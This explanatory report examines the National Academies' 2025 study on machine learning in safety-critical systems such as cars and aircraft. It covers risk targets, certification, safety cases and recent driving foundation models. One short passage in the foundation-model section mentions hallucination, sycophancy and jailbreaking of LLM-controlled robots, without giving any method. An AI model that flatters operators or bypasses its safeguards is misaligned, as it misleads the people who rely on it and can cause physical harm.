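# The National Academies Research Agenda for Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems

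## The study and the safety engineering it builds on

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) examines the use of machine learning in cars, aircraft, medical devices, robots and the power grid. Machine learning produces software by fitting it to data, whereas a conventional programmer writes out rules. These systems are safety-critical, meaning that their failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. The study committee found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers differ in methods, standards and culture, and that they must reconcile those differences before society can benefit from learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from training) in such systems. The committee calls for a new engineering discipline drawn from both fields and identifies ten research gaps.

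*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes two committee members on how machine-learning research differs from safety engineering. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, said that machine-learning research has generally concentrated on accuracy in the average case, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake means hitting a pedestrian or a factory worker. George Pappas, the chair, said that safety engineers design by restricting the domain until they reach the performance they need, while machine-learning researchers want one model that works across all environments.

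### Origin and scope

The National Academies are private institutions that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. Their consensus studies go through independent peer review and, unlike their workshop proceedings, represent the Academies' position. The Computer Science and Telecommunications Board, which dates from 1986, ran this consensus study. The board's purpose, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Science and Engineering Data in the Information Age* (2012), is to give the federal government independent advice on computing and communications.

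Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic foundation rather than a federal agency, funded the study. It recommended a grant of $309,441 under its programme on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The foundation announced its new name, Coefficient Giving, on 18 November 2025, about four weeks after the report came out (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, chaired a committee of eleven, which became ten when Werner Damm of the University of Oldenburg resigned in July 2024. According to the affiliations listed by the National Academies, eight of the remaining ten came from universities and the other two from IBM and Microsoft. The committee heard from industry researchers, automation experts and safety professionals, but none of its members worked for a carmaker, an aircraft manufacturer or a regulator.

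The committee's statement of task, printed in an appendix, contains eight sets of questions about the trustworthiness of machine learning, "especially very large or complex models". They include what it means for a system with a learned part to be correct, and what assurance anyone can give when nobody can see how a model reaches its output. They also include how the robustness of today's models compares with what certified systems must show, and how monitoring in operation could let a system or its operators fall back to a safe state. The task also covers what research to fund and how to measure the cost of failures. It allows findings and conclusions but not recommendations. Some findings come close to recommendations, such as the finding that "new standards, regulations, and testing methods are needed", but the committee does not tell any agency or company to develop them.

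The report came out in October 2025 and describes knowledge and practice as of the end of 2024, so by December 2026 its information is almost two years old. The committee warned that new methods and new safety problems would probably appear after publication.

The report covers only physical harm. The committee concentrated on cyber-physical systems, in which computers control machinery, and left out purely digital systems such as chatbots, though it acknowledged that these can also cause harm. It also set aside the wider debate known as "AI safety" because, it said, the concerns in that debate are "broader and less well defined" than the concepts safety engineers use, and extend beyond injury and damage to privacy, fairness, inequality and ethics.

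That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because the methods in the rest of this section all start from an identifiable harm whose frequency can be estimated, and injuries are easier to count than injustices. But the committee's list of wider concerns is strange. It leaves out the loss of human control over advanced AI, which many AI safety researchers consider the main problem. It also includes trustworthiness, even though the statement of task uses that word for what the committee had to study.

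The committee also excluded cybersecurity and any in-depth treatment of the people who operate or ride in the machine, leaving both to other studies.

### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

The National Academies committee adapts its basic definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk is a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. The committee does not fix the function; the simplest choice is to multiply the two and add up over everything that can go wrong:

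risk = Σ (frequency of harm × severity of harm)

By this formula, an accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills a hundred people once a century carry the same risk. The public rarely sees them as equal, so engineers often keep frequency and severity separate, as the two axes of a grid. Engineers can also reduce either one. For example, a car that brakes earlier avoids some collisions and makes others slower and less deadly.

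Every system carries some risk, so the committee calls a system safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, which is the level that society accepts in a given context. People accept more risk from an aircraft in military use than from the same aircraft carrying passengers, and the Wright brothers accepted far more than any airline could today. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who took one flight every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

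Engineers cannot calculate how much risk should be tolerated, so they have to debate it with companies, regulators and the public. If the tolerated risk is too high, people get hurt, and if it is too low, useful inventions never come into use.

Once the line is set, designers divide the work of getting below it among the parts of the system. Safety standards grade each part by how much depends on it, using a safety integrity level (SIL) that usually runs from 1 to 4. The committee's examples are traffic lights at SIL 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls at SIL 4. The scale comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for programmable safety equipment, and carmakers and aircraft makers have their own scales based on the same idea. A higher level requires more redundancy, stricter testing and tighter limits on design and operation. For the most critical subsystems, the committee cites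 failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

### One hazard, from analysis to test

Functional safety is the practice of finding the hazards that faults can cause and showing that safeguards reduce them enough. Automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is close, is a convenient example. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has adopted a standard that requires all new light vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians and other cars. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, but Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that litigation and a freeze by the Trump administration have left it unclear whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect.

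The National Academies committee divides a functional safety assessment into eight steps. Applied to braking, with invented but realistic numbers, they run as follows.

1. Hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong and what could cause it. The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian because a camera cable has worked loose. Or a corrupted signal might make it brake hard on an empty motorway, so that the lorry behind runs into it.
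2. Risk assessment. They estimate how likely each hazard is and how bad its consequences would be. A missed pedestrian may well die. Needless braking usually does less damage, but it can happen at any moment of any journey.
3. Mitigation development. They choose a safeguard for each hazard: a radar to back up the camera, say, and a self-check that finds a dead sensor and warns the driver.
4. Safety requirements specification. They turn the safeguards into statements that somebody can test. One might read: at speeds up to 50 km/h, in daylight, on a dry or wet road, the car shall stop before it reaches an adult who is walking across its path.
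5. Design and development. They build the system and give each part its share of the requirement. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If it can slow by 5 metres per second every second on a wet road, it needs 13.9² / (2 × 5), or about 19 metres, to stop. Detection and the build-up of brake pressure take perhaps half a second, which adds 7 metres. So the camera software has to pick out the pedestrian from at least 26 metres away.
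6. Verification and validation. In verification, engineers check that they have built what the specification describes, for instance that the software does find pedestrians at 26 metres. In validation, they check that what they specified serves its purpose.
7. Maintenance and monitoring. They watch the cars in service for faults and wear, and repair or update them.
8. Certification and documentation. They record the whole process, including every later change, and in some industries submit it to an authority for approval.

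The difference between verification and validation in step 6 is important, despite their similar names. One of NHTSA's test scenarios has a pedestrian cross the road from behind an obstruction. Suppose she comes into view 15 metres ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road will hit her even if it meets the 26-metre specification perfectly. This car would pass verification. Validation ought to catch the problem, and the remedy is a better requirement, such as a lower speed next to parked vehicles. A better camera would not help, because the pedestrian was hidden until she was 15 metres away.

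### The V-model

Safety engineers usually draw the development process as a letter V. The left side runs down from requirements for the whole system to specifications for single parts. Engineers write the code and build the hardware at the bottom. The right side runs up through testing, from single parts to the whole system, and each level of testing checks against the requirements or specifications at the same level on the left.

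| Going down: what engineers write | In the braking example | Going up: how they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the whole system | Stop before reaching a pedestrian, at up to 50 km/h | Drive the finished car at a moving dummy on a test track |
| Design of the system | Camera and radar feed a controller, which commands the brakes | Connect the parts and measure the time from detection to braking |
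| Specification of each component | Detect a pedestrian at 26 metres | Run the detector alone on images of pedestrians at known distances |

Customer acceptance, deployment and maintenance follow the last tests. The process is meant to catch mistakes early, because an error in the requirements is much cheaper to correct before the car is built. Safety engineers also give verification and validation to a separate team, so that a developer who misunderstands a requirement does not also design the test for it.

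Software companies have moved towards a looser cycle called DevOps, in which they continually develop, release, monitor and revise. The committee describes it as a newer alternative, but the V remains the usual process for safety-critical work. The V depends on a written specification at every level on the left, because the testers on the right need one to test against.

### Harm without a fault

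In the examples so far, something broke: a cable, a signal, or a sensor. A car can also hurt someone when every part works as designed and a technician would find nothing to repair. For example, a man might crouch in the road at dusk to pick up a bag. The camera delivers a clear picture and the computer runs without error, but the software does not classify him as a person.

Functional safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, deal with faults. A separate 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", ISO 21448, covers the risk that remains when a system operates as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. For example, a driver might read messages at the wheel because the car has always braked for him.

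A learned component runs on ordinary computer hardware, which can fail in ways that functional safety has decades of experience with. But its typical mistakes come from its training rather than from broken hardware. For example, a detector can mistake a crouching man for a bin even when all its hardware is working. Self-checks for broken parts won't detect this mistake, and a second identical copy of the detector, which would protect against a broken chip, will make the same mistake at the same moment.

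### The safety case

Engineers in many industries write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that "the braking function is acceptably safe on urban roads at up to 50 km/h". Narrower claims support it, such as that the engineers have found the hazards, that each hazard has a safeguard, and that the safeguards work. Analyses, test results and design records provide evidence for each of these claims. The committee gives UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, as an example of this method. It requires every safety claim to have both evidence and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

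People have already written such arguments for learned components. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency braking system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They came from Swedish research institutions and engineering firms, so the two communities had begun to work together in at least one place before the committee finished its study.

A safety case holds only for the use it states. Engineers describe that use by an operational domain, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. For a self-driving car, these include the roads, speeds, weather and light. The safety case does not apply outside those conditions, even if the car can still drive. The committee uses the term slightly inconsistently. The report's summary defines the operational domain as the domain that the training data cover, whereas the chapter on system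 engineering allows for training data that leave parts of the domain uncovered. The second usage is more helpful because it allows for a difference between the conditions the designers said the system would handle and those it was trained on.

Even a well-defined domain can contain surprises. A warehouse with fixed shelves and known vehicles comes close to what the committee calls a closed world, one that engineers can map and model completely. A city street is an open world, where a car will eventually meet an object that nobody anticipated. The committee sees the promise of letting machines work in open worlds as one of the main attractions of machine learning.

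### Training, loss and neural networks

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, often millions or billions of them. For pedestrian detection the input is an image. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the results on, until the last layer gives an output such as "pedestrian, 0.93". In supervised learning, the commonest way to set the parameters, people first label a large collection of images with the right answers. A loss function then measures how wrong the network is on them, typically as an average:

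L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the network's output with parameters θ, and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch between output and label. Training is a search for parameters that make L small. An algorithm calculates which way to nudge each parameter to reduce L, nudges them all, and repeats this many times. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are first trained on very broad data to predict missing pieces of text or images, and then trained again on a narrower task.

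No one writes down what a pedestrian looks like. The loss rarely reaches zero, and even a loss of zero on the training images would not guarantee the same on new ones. Theorems bound the error on new data, but the committee notes that they rest on assumptions that practice violates. Because the formula averages over all the training images, rare failures have little effect on the result. If one training image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, a network that misses every such person and gets everything else right is still right on 99.9 per cent of the training images.

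## The safety engineers' case for proof before use

Safety engineers put the burden of proof on a machine's designers, who must show that its risk is tolerable before the public depends on it. To do so, they restrict the conditions in which it may operate, write down what each part must do, trace every line of code to a requirement and gather evidence that the safeguards work. A detector that gets 99.9 per cent of its test images right may be very good, but that accuracy alone doesn't meet any of these demands.

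Civil aviation has worked this position out most fully. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, publishes *System Design and Analysis* (2024) as guidance for companies seeking approval for an airliner design. It tells engineers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. They must also consider further failures on the same flight, including undetected ones. The FAA expects most designs to need at least two protective techniques, such as backup systems, physical separation, crew warnings and safety margins.

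### The aviation record

Safety engineers can point to aviation's safety record. The committee reported a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for 2022. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports a risk of 0.06 for 2024 and 0.17 for 2025, with a five-year average of 0.12. The measure weights each accident by the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts the same whether the aircraft held 20 people or 300.

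Airliners crash so rarely that a single year's figure means little. Two accidents, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for more than 77 per cent of the deaths on board in 2025. The trend over a longer period is more informative. The fatal accident rate fell from one for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to proof before use. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and accident investigators all contributed, and aircraft fly in surroundings that airports and controllers keep orderly. But the record shows that very low risk is achievable under rules that require evidence first, so safety engineers can fairly ask for a good reason before anyone relaxes those rules.

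### Where one in a billion comes from

In aviation, the 10⁻⁹ limit on failure rates goes back to Concorde. By the FAA's account, the British aviation authority of the 1960s took the chance of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that hazards in the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of those accidents, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all of these hazards together. Checking that total across every hazard proved impractical. So the authority assumed that an airliner had at most a hundred ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

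10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

All three inputs are round guesses. The FAA has kept the resulting figure because aircraft designed using it and the rule against single failures have proved acceptably safe in service. It adds that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate.

The target applies to a catastrophic failure condition, such as the loss of all flight controls, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. The limit loosens to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for conditions that might kill or seriously injure a few people, and to 10⁻⁵ for those that might cause lesser injuries or add significantly to the crew's workload.

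No single part has to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Suppose a control channel fails once in a million hours, and on any given flight there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. The aircraft then loses both at a rate of 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently, and the FAA expects a separate analysis to confirm that they do. Two copies of one neural network would not qualify, because they make the same mistakes. With narrow exceptions, the FAA also refuses to accept a design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. An engineer who applied that rule to machine learning would reject any aircraft that a single network's mistake could bring down, even if the network almost never made one.

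The National Academies committee compares the 10⁻⁹ target with results on ImageNet, a benchmark in which software names the object in a photograph and a 5 per cent error rate counts as excellent. It concludes that statistical learning alone cannot realistically close the gap. But the ImageNet figure measures errors per photograph, while the target measures failures of a whole function. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a car does not crash each time its software misreads one of them. If the errors were independent, a detector that failed on 5 per cent of pictures would fail on seven in a row less than once in a billion tries (0.05⁷ is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰).

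Errors in successive pictures are not independent, though. A crouching man who looks like a bin in one picture will probably look like a bin in the next, so extra pictures add much less protection than they would if the errors were independent. The committee is probably right that learning alone won't reach the target, but the gap between 95 per cent and nine nines is a poor measure of how far short it falls. Nobody can settle the matter just by running the machine, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

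### Testing every line of a neural network

Safety assessments for airliners assign no failure rate to ordinary software, which is awkward for anyone who holds learned components to a rate of 10⁻⁹. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) explain the practice in *AFE 87*, their report on a project in which Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the FAA and others studied how to certify machine learning. Engineers grade each piece of software from A to E by the worst hazard it could contribute to and develop it with matching strictness. They then assume that no remaining design error will cause that hazard.

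Nobody has shown that conventional flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so an advocate of machine learning could call it a double standard to demand that proof of learned systems. The engineers answer that they know what each line of the conventional code is for and have ways to check it.

DO-178C, the aviation industry's guidance on software, contains two of those ways. One is tracing, in which engineers link each requirement to the code that carries it out, and each piece of code back to a requirement. The other is structural coverage, in which engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. If some code never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the program contains something nobody asked for.

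Under a conventional braking rule, a car brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and the gap is shorter than the stopping distance. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This rule needs three tests, one with an obstacle at a short distance, one with an obstacle at a long distance, and one with no obstacle. The engineer learns something from each test about how the car will behave on the road.

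The code of a simple neural network looks more like this:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = bias + sum of (weight × input)
        output = total if total > 0, otherwise 0
```

Processing a single photograph runs every line of this code, perhaps millions of times. It also tests both outcomes of the only decision in the loop, because some totals are above zero and others below. If the program ends with a threshold, such as reporting a pedestrian when the score exceeds 0.5, a second photograph that scores on the other side of the threshold completes the coverage. An untrained network full of random numbers could also get perfect coverage, so the engineer has learned almost nothing about which people the car will detect.

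Coverage works for the braking rule because the branches in the code match distinctions that matter on the road. In the network, the difference between a person and a bin lies in the weights, which the coverage tool treats as data. As Redman and colleagues point out, an engineer can print all the weights and connections, but these do not describe any intended behaviour, so the engineer cannot trace them back to a requirement. Engineers therefore lose their evidence that the software does what they asked and nothing else.

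Safety engineers need not rely on coverage testing forever. Redman and colleagues describe an FAA initiative to define what any certified system must satisfy, whatever its technology. The developers' written intent must match what the system should do, the system must follow that intent under foreseeable conditions, and any part of the system that the intent doesn't require must be harmless. A developer could in principle show all this for a neural network without coverage testing, but Redman and colleagues think the new framework would not make it any easier.

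Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), writing for NASA, propose some of those other means in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*. They recommend that developers show, among other things, how well the data and the tested inputs cover the requirements. They mainly consider networks that stop learning before they enter service, and they do not settle how much evidence is enough for a component of a given criticality. For ordinary code, coverage helps answer that question because engineers must reach a minimum level of it before they stop testing.

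### Opaque parameters and IEC 61508

Besides testing, software assurance relies heavily on people reviewing the design for mistakes, especially at the stricter levels. But the National Academies committee says nobody can inspect a large network's internals to find errors or gaps in what its training data covered. Researchers can see that the network extracts features from an image, but they have trouble working out what those features are.

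Reviewing the data instead is also difficult, because people and networks are sensitive to different things. In one of the committee's examples, a slight change to a photograph of a school bus makes an image classifier label it an ostrich, though a person sees no change. A reviewer who approved the original photograph would have no reason to worry about the altered one.

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, reports that the software part of IEC 61508 lists AI as "not recommended" at any safety integrity level above SIL 1 and is neutral at SIL 1. Going by the committee's examples of the levels, a learned component could run traffic lights without going against this advice, but could not fly an airliner.

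People in the field describe such rules in stronger terms than "not recommended." *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), a paper on critical infrastructure, describes AI as having been forbidden in industries under IEC 61508. The National Academies committee reports that standards for some domains explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning. "Not recommended" is weaker than a ban, but a company that ignored the advice would have to defend its choice to the product's assessor.

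European railway engineers plan to amend *Railway Applications*, the standard for railway software, to acknowledge the potential of machine learning, but only in areas that are not critical to safety. Newer standards written for learned components go further, but not everyone thinks they have solved the problem of verifying and validating such components in safety-critical applications. Ladkin (2024) still calls this an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a commentary on an international guidance document about AI in safety functions.

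### Leveson's objection to failure rates

Some safety engineers think their field pays too much attention to how often parts fail. The best known is Nancy Leveson, author of *Engineering a Safer World*. The textbook chapter *Safety* retells her example of a tank that holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises too high is a better investment, and with one in place, thinner walls may be safe enough.

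On this view, many accidents happen even though every part meets its specification, because the parts interact in a way that nobody foresaw or the requirements rest on a false assumption about the world. The braking car met its 26-metre specification and still hit a pedestrian because of a false assumption. An unforeseen interaction could occur if a detector reports a pedestrian only when its confidence is high, and a route planner treats the absence of a report as a clear road. Both parts would work as designed, but the car could hit a pedestrian whom the detector had picked up with low confidence.

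Aviation practice is closer to Leveson's view than it seems from the argument over numbers. The FAA wants engineers to consider errors in the requirements as well as broken parts, and it will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience shows that the failure can happen. The disagreement is mostly about where engineers should spend their effort.

Leveson's argument implies that a learned component need not be nearly perfect, since designers can build a safe system from unreliable parts if something else prevents a mistake from turning into an accident. It also implies that making a network more accurate, or more resistant to small changes in the image, is not enough to make a system safe, because these improvements make mistakes rarer but do nothing about what happens after one. Under this argument, engineers also have to work out how the network will interact with everything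 around it, which is hard when nobody can describe what the network does.

### Open worlds

Critics of the traditional position object that it asks for specifications nobody can write. Redman and colleagues, who come from aerospace, concede much of this. They ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian or a car would be, and accept that such a task is "not entirely specifiable". They also say that a training set is not an adequate substitute, at least with the technology and practice of 2020. The problem is worse in an open world, where no list of objects is ever complete.

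Safety engineers can answer that if nobody can say what a component must do, it should be kept out of a critical role. They can also write the requirement at a different level. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, but an engineer can require the car to drive slowly enough to stop within the road it has found to be clear. This rule covers a person, a bin and a mattress without naming any of them. The FAA's design principles apply the same idea by including margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions". But the car still has to tell clear road from everything else, and if it uses a camera to do that, it probably relies on another learned component.

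The engineers' other answer, suggested by Redman and colleagues, is to limit a learned component's operation to conditions that its training and verification have covered. This suits a warehouse, or an airliner that flies between fenced runways along routes that controllers keep clear. On a public street, though, nobody can stop people from bringing unexpected objects into the road. A developer can reduce such surprises by restricting the car to quiet roads in daylight, but this gives up much of what made machine learning attractive.

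Change over time makes this even harder. Redman and colleagues recommend that developers fix a network's parameters before certification and certify it again before releasing any update. The National Academies committee says that systems in open worlds need a continuous loop in which engineers find something new, collect data on it, retrain the component and adjust the controls. If a new type of electric scooter appears in a city, a car company that follows both pieces of advice must retrain its software on the scooter and have it certified again before releasing the update. Until then, the company must either keep using the old software, which has a known gap, or take its cars off the road.

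## The machine-learning case for learning what cannot be written down

Machine-learning researchers can agree with safety engineers about what learned components lack and still reject the engineers' conclusion. Nobody can write a full specification for recognising pedestrians, so a carmaker that refuses to use a learned detector has to use a worse detector or leave the job to the driver alone.

### Recognising a pedestrian without rules

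A programmer writing a rule for detecting pedestrians might start with an upright shape, about 1.7 metres tall, on two legs. This rule misses children, a man crouching over his bag, a woman in a wheelchair and anyone half hidden behind a parked car. Each exception needs another rule, and as the rules get looser they also match postboxes and road signs. People recognise pedestrians without effort but can't explain how, so the programmer can't get the rules by asking them.

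Before deep learning, engineers designed measurements by hand, such as the direction of the edges in each patch of an image, and then had software combine them. The National Academies committee credits deep learning with removing this manual step, because its many-layered networks learn from the images which measurements to make. The committee reports that the error rate on ImageNet fell from 26 per cent with traditional methods to less than 3 per cent with deep learning.

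That is a huge improvement, though the measure is probably generous. The committee does not name it, but the figures match the annual ImageNet contest, which counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the software's five best guesses. Error rates on the first guess are considerably higher, and a braking system may have to act on its first guess. Still, if both methods were scored the same way, deep learning made less than an eighth as many mistakes.

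Tesla applies the argument to judgement as well as perception. According to the trade news site Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that a car must constantly make small value judgements, such as whether to go round a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. He argued that a network trained on human driving learns what people value in these situations. But people also speed and follow too closely, and a network that imitates them can learn to do the same.

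Machine-learning researchers also expect wider data and larger models to help systems handle more unexpected situations. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead while the lanes beside it are clear. Software that only looks for free space would drive past. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has added a model trained using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and says this model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Nobody has to write a rule about burning vehicles, because the model has general knowledge about fire. The example shows why researchers want broad models for situations that can't all be listed in advance, though Waymo doesn't report how often this works.

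### What the committee credits to machine learning

The National Academies committee calls machine learning indispensable to the car industry, which uses it for collision warnings, lane keeping and lane changes. It expects further automation to help disabled people travel and to make freight cheaper.

Its most striking example for control is drone racing. Researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards the ones that earn the most reward. Their drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second and improved on earlier methods from control theory. But the human champions won easily when the track changed slightly.

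In surgery, researchers have steered needles automatically through the tissue of a live pig. Most surgical applications are narrower, such as identifying organs, tracking instruments or learning to suture a cut. Developers usually make them safe by having an expert supervise or work alongside the machine.

That approach is harder to use in factories. The committee hopes that general-purpose robots will take over hazardous jobs that require human dexterity and that manufacturers struggle to fill. But it cites studies showing that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and each person has to watch more robots. A factory supervisor can't watch fifty robots as closely as a surgeon can watch one needle. Few factories were using general-purpose robots in production when the committee wrote.

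For infrastructure, the committee lists uses such as forecasting electricity demand, anticipating accidents in bad weather and predicting floods in time to evacuate people. These are mostly potential benefits. Across all these fields, the committee has much more evidence of what machines can do than of injuries or power cuts they have prevented.

### Benchmark culture

A benchmark is a fixed set of data with known answers and an agreed way of scoring, so research groups can compare their methods on it. The National Academies committee says that one benchmark, ImageNet, spurred the development of deep learning for vision. The committee wants more benchmarks, but it criticises what researchers usually measure with them.

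One problem is the reliance on average accuracy. A benchmark that weights every picture equally penalises a network as much for confusing two dog breeds as for failing to detect a child.

Researchers also tend to judge a component in isolation. The committee contrasts this "learner-centric" evaluation with "application-centric" evaluation, which tests the whole system where people will use it. For example, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. A benchmark of single photographs might count three wrong labels, but it wouldn't measure the delay.

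The committee separates three qualities that an evaluation could test. Reliability is good performance in expected conditions, robustness is good performance when conditions differ slightly, and resilience is the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. It finds that researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models, recently turned to robustness, and largely neglected resilience. This neglect weakens the case for machine learning, because one of the main reasons given for using it is that it can cope with the unexpected.

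The committee also complains that researchers prefer models that work everywhere. It attributes this preference to culture, but companies have a business reason for it too. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British driving-software company Wayve, says that building a separate network for each application would overload the company. One general model spreads the cost over all the company's customers, so safety engineers who ask for a narrower model are also asking the company to give up some of those savings.

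### Foundation models

Foundation models, which are trained on very broad data, take this preference furthest. The National Academies committee thinks their breadth could be an advantage where conditions vary and could help people work with machines. In one of its examples, a user tells a household robot in ordinary words where things belong, and the robot tidies up accordingly.

The committee also reports that language models are good at translating plain language into formal specifications, which are requirements that a computer can check. Take the sentence "if a pedestrian is in the way and the car is running out of room, it must brake at once". A formal version might be:

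always: (pedestrian in path AND gap < stopping distance + 5 m) → brakes on within 0.5 seconds

Software can test this formula against thousands of recorded or simulated journeys. An engineer who knows braking but not formal logic could write the English sentence and let a model translate it, though someone would have to check that the translation had not dropped a condition. The formula still uses "pedestrian in path" without defining it, so the translation helps with the requirements around the detector but doesn't specify what the detector should recognise.

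The committee's first worry about foundation models is hallucination, in which a model produces false information, such as made-up details in a medical summary. Another is sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to want. An operator who asks "this valve is safe to open, isn't it?" could get a yes only because they seem to want one.

Users can also jailbreak these models by wording a request so that the model bypasses its safeguards. The committee's example comes from research that Pappas, its chair, co-wrote on jailbreaking robots controlled by language models. Such a robot can hit someone, so the risk extends beyond the harmful text that a jailbroken chatbot produces.

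Foundation models and their training data are also so large that explaining an output or tracing it to its source is virtually impossible. If a detector learned from a million labelled photographs, an engineer could search them for crouching men, but searching data on the scale of the internet is much harder. The committee concludes that foundation models have immense potential but fall short of safety standards.

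### Models that link vision, language and action

Since the committee's cut-off at the end of 2024, developers have moved quickly to build foundation models for driving. Many are vision-language-action models, which use camera images and text to plan the vehicle's movement. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) considers them particularly promising for rare and ambiguous situations.

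*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a driving model that receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. The model generates a short explanation that links something in the scene to a driving decision, such as slowing down because a cyclist is moving into the lane. It then generates a path for about the next six seconds, which a second network turns into smooth motion the car can follow. NVIDIA trained the model on examples with such explanations, then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning and actions that matched it.

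The model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only paths. In simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. In road tests, the language model running in the car responded in 99 milliseconds, which is fast enough to be useful. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres in that time.

The explanations don't solve the problem of opacity. NVIDIA reports that reinforcement learning improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37 per cent, so the two did not always match before that training. Even when they do match, an engineer can't assume that the explanation shows what caused the action.

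The model builds on Cosmos-Reason, which NVIDIA made for "physical AI", a term that covers both robots and vehicles. Only about 25,000 of the curated examples in its training concerned driving, compared with 3.7 million question-and-answer examples about the physical world in general. Robots and cars can thus share a base model. In robotics, the National Academies committee found that foundation models had labelled objects and broken tasks into steps in experiments, but it considered real-time action and safety guarantees unsolved.

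NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, an open model with 34 billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest Alpamayo-R1 model in its scaling tests. The company presents it as a tool for developing automated vehicles, including labelling data. NVIDIA does not rely on such a model alone to keep a car safe. Its vehicle platform runs a conventional safety system alongside the learned one, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion*.

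Wayve (2025) makes the boldest claim about breadth, arguing that one model can work across continents, types of vehicle and driving cultures. Zenzic, a British organisation that promotes self-driving technology, repeats the company's claim that it drove in more than 500 cities without tuning the model for any of them. Chan (2026), in *Self-driving taxis hit London*, describes a Wayve car steering around jaywalkers, cyclists and roadworks on a London test run.

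These demonstrations show impressive flexibility, but driving in 500 cities is little evidence of how often the car makes a serious mistake in any of them. Wayve is more cautious in its plans than in its claims. Its London service with Uber still has a safety driver, according to Futurum's *Wayve and Uber Put British AI on London's Roads*. The system it plans to offer in consumer cars in 2027 will also start under driver supervision, as The Robot Report notes.

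### Whether scale alone will close the gap

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo agrees with much of the machine-learning case but rejects the idea that a bigger model is enough. It found that a few large models worked better than many small ones, and that learning from data worked better than "brittle human priors". However, it warns against pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands, because engineers have trouble understanding their decisions. It therefore checks every planned path with a separate system, which itself uses AI.

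Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). As Axios points out, Waymo benefits if regulators adopt standards that its newer rivals struggle to meet. Waymo's experience gives the claim a lot of weight, but the company has not published the comparison that would let others check it.

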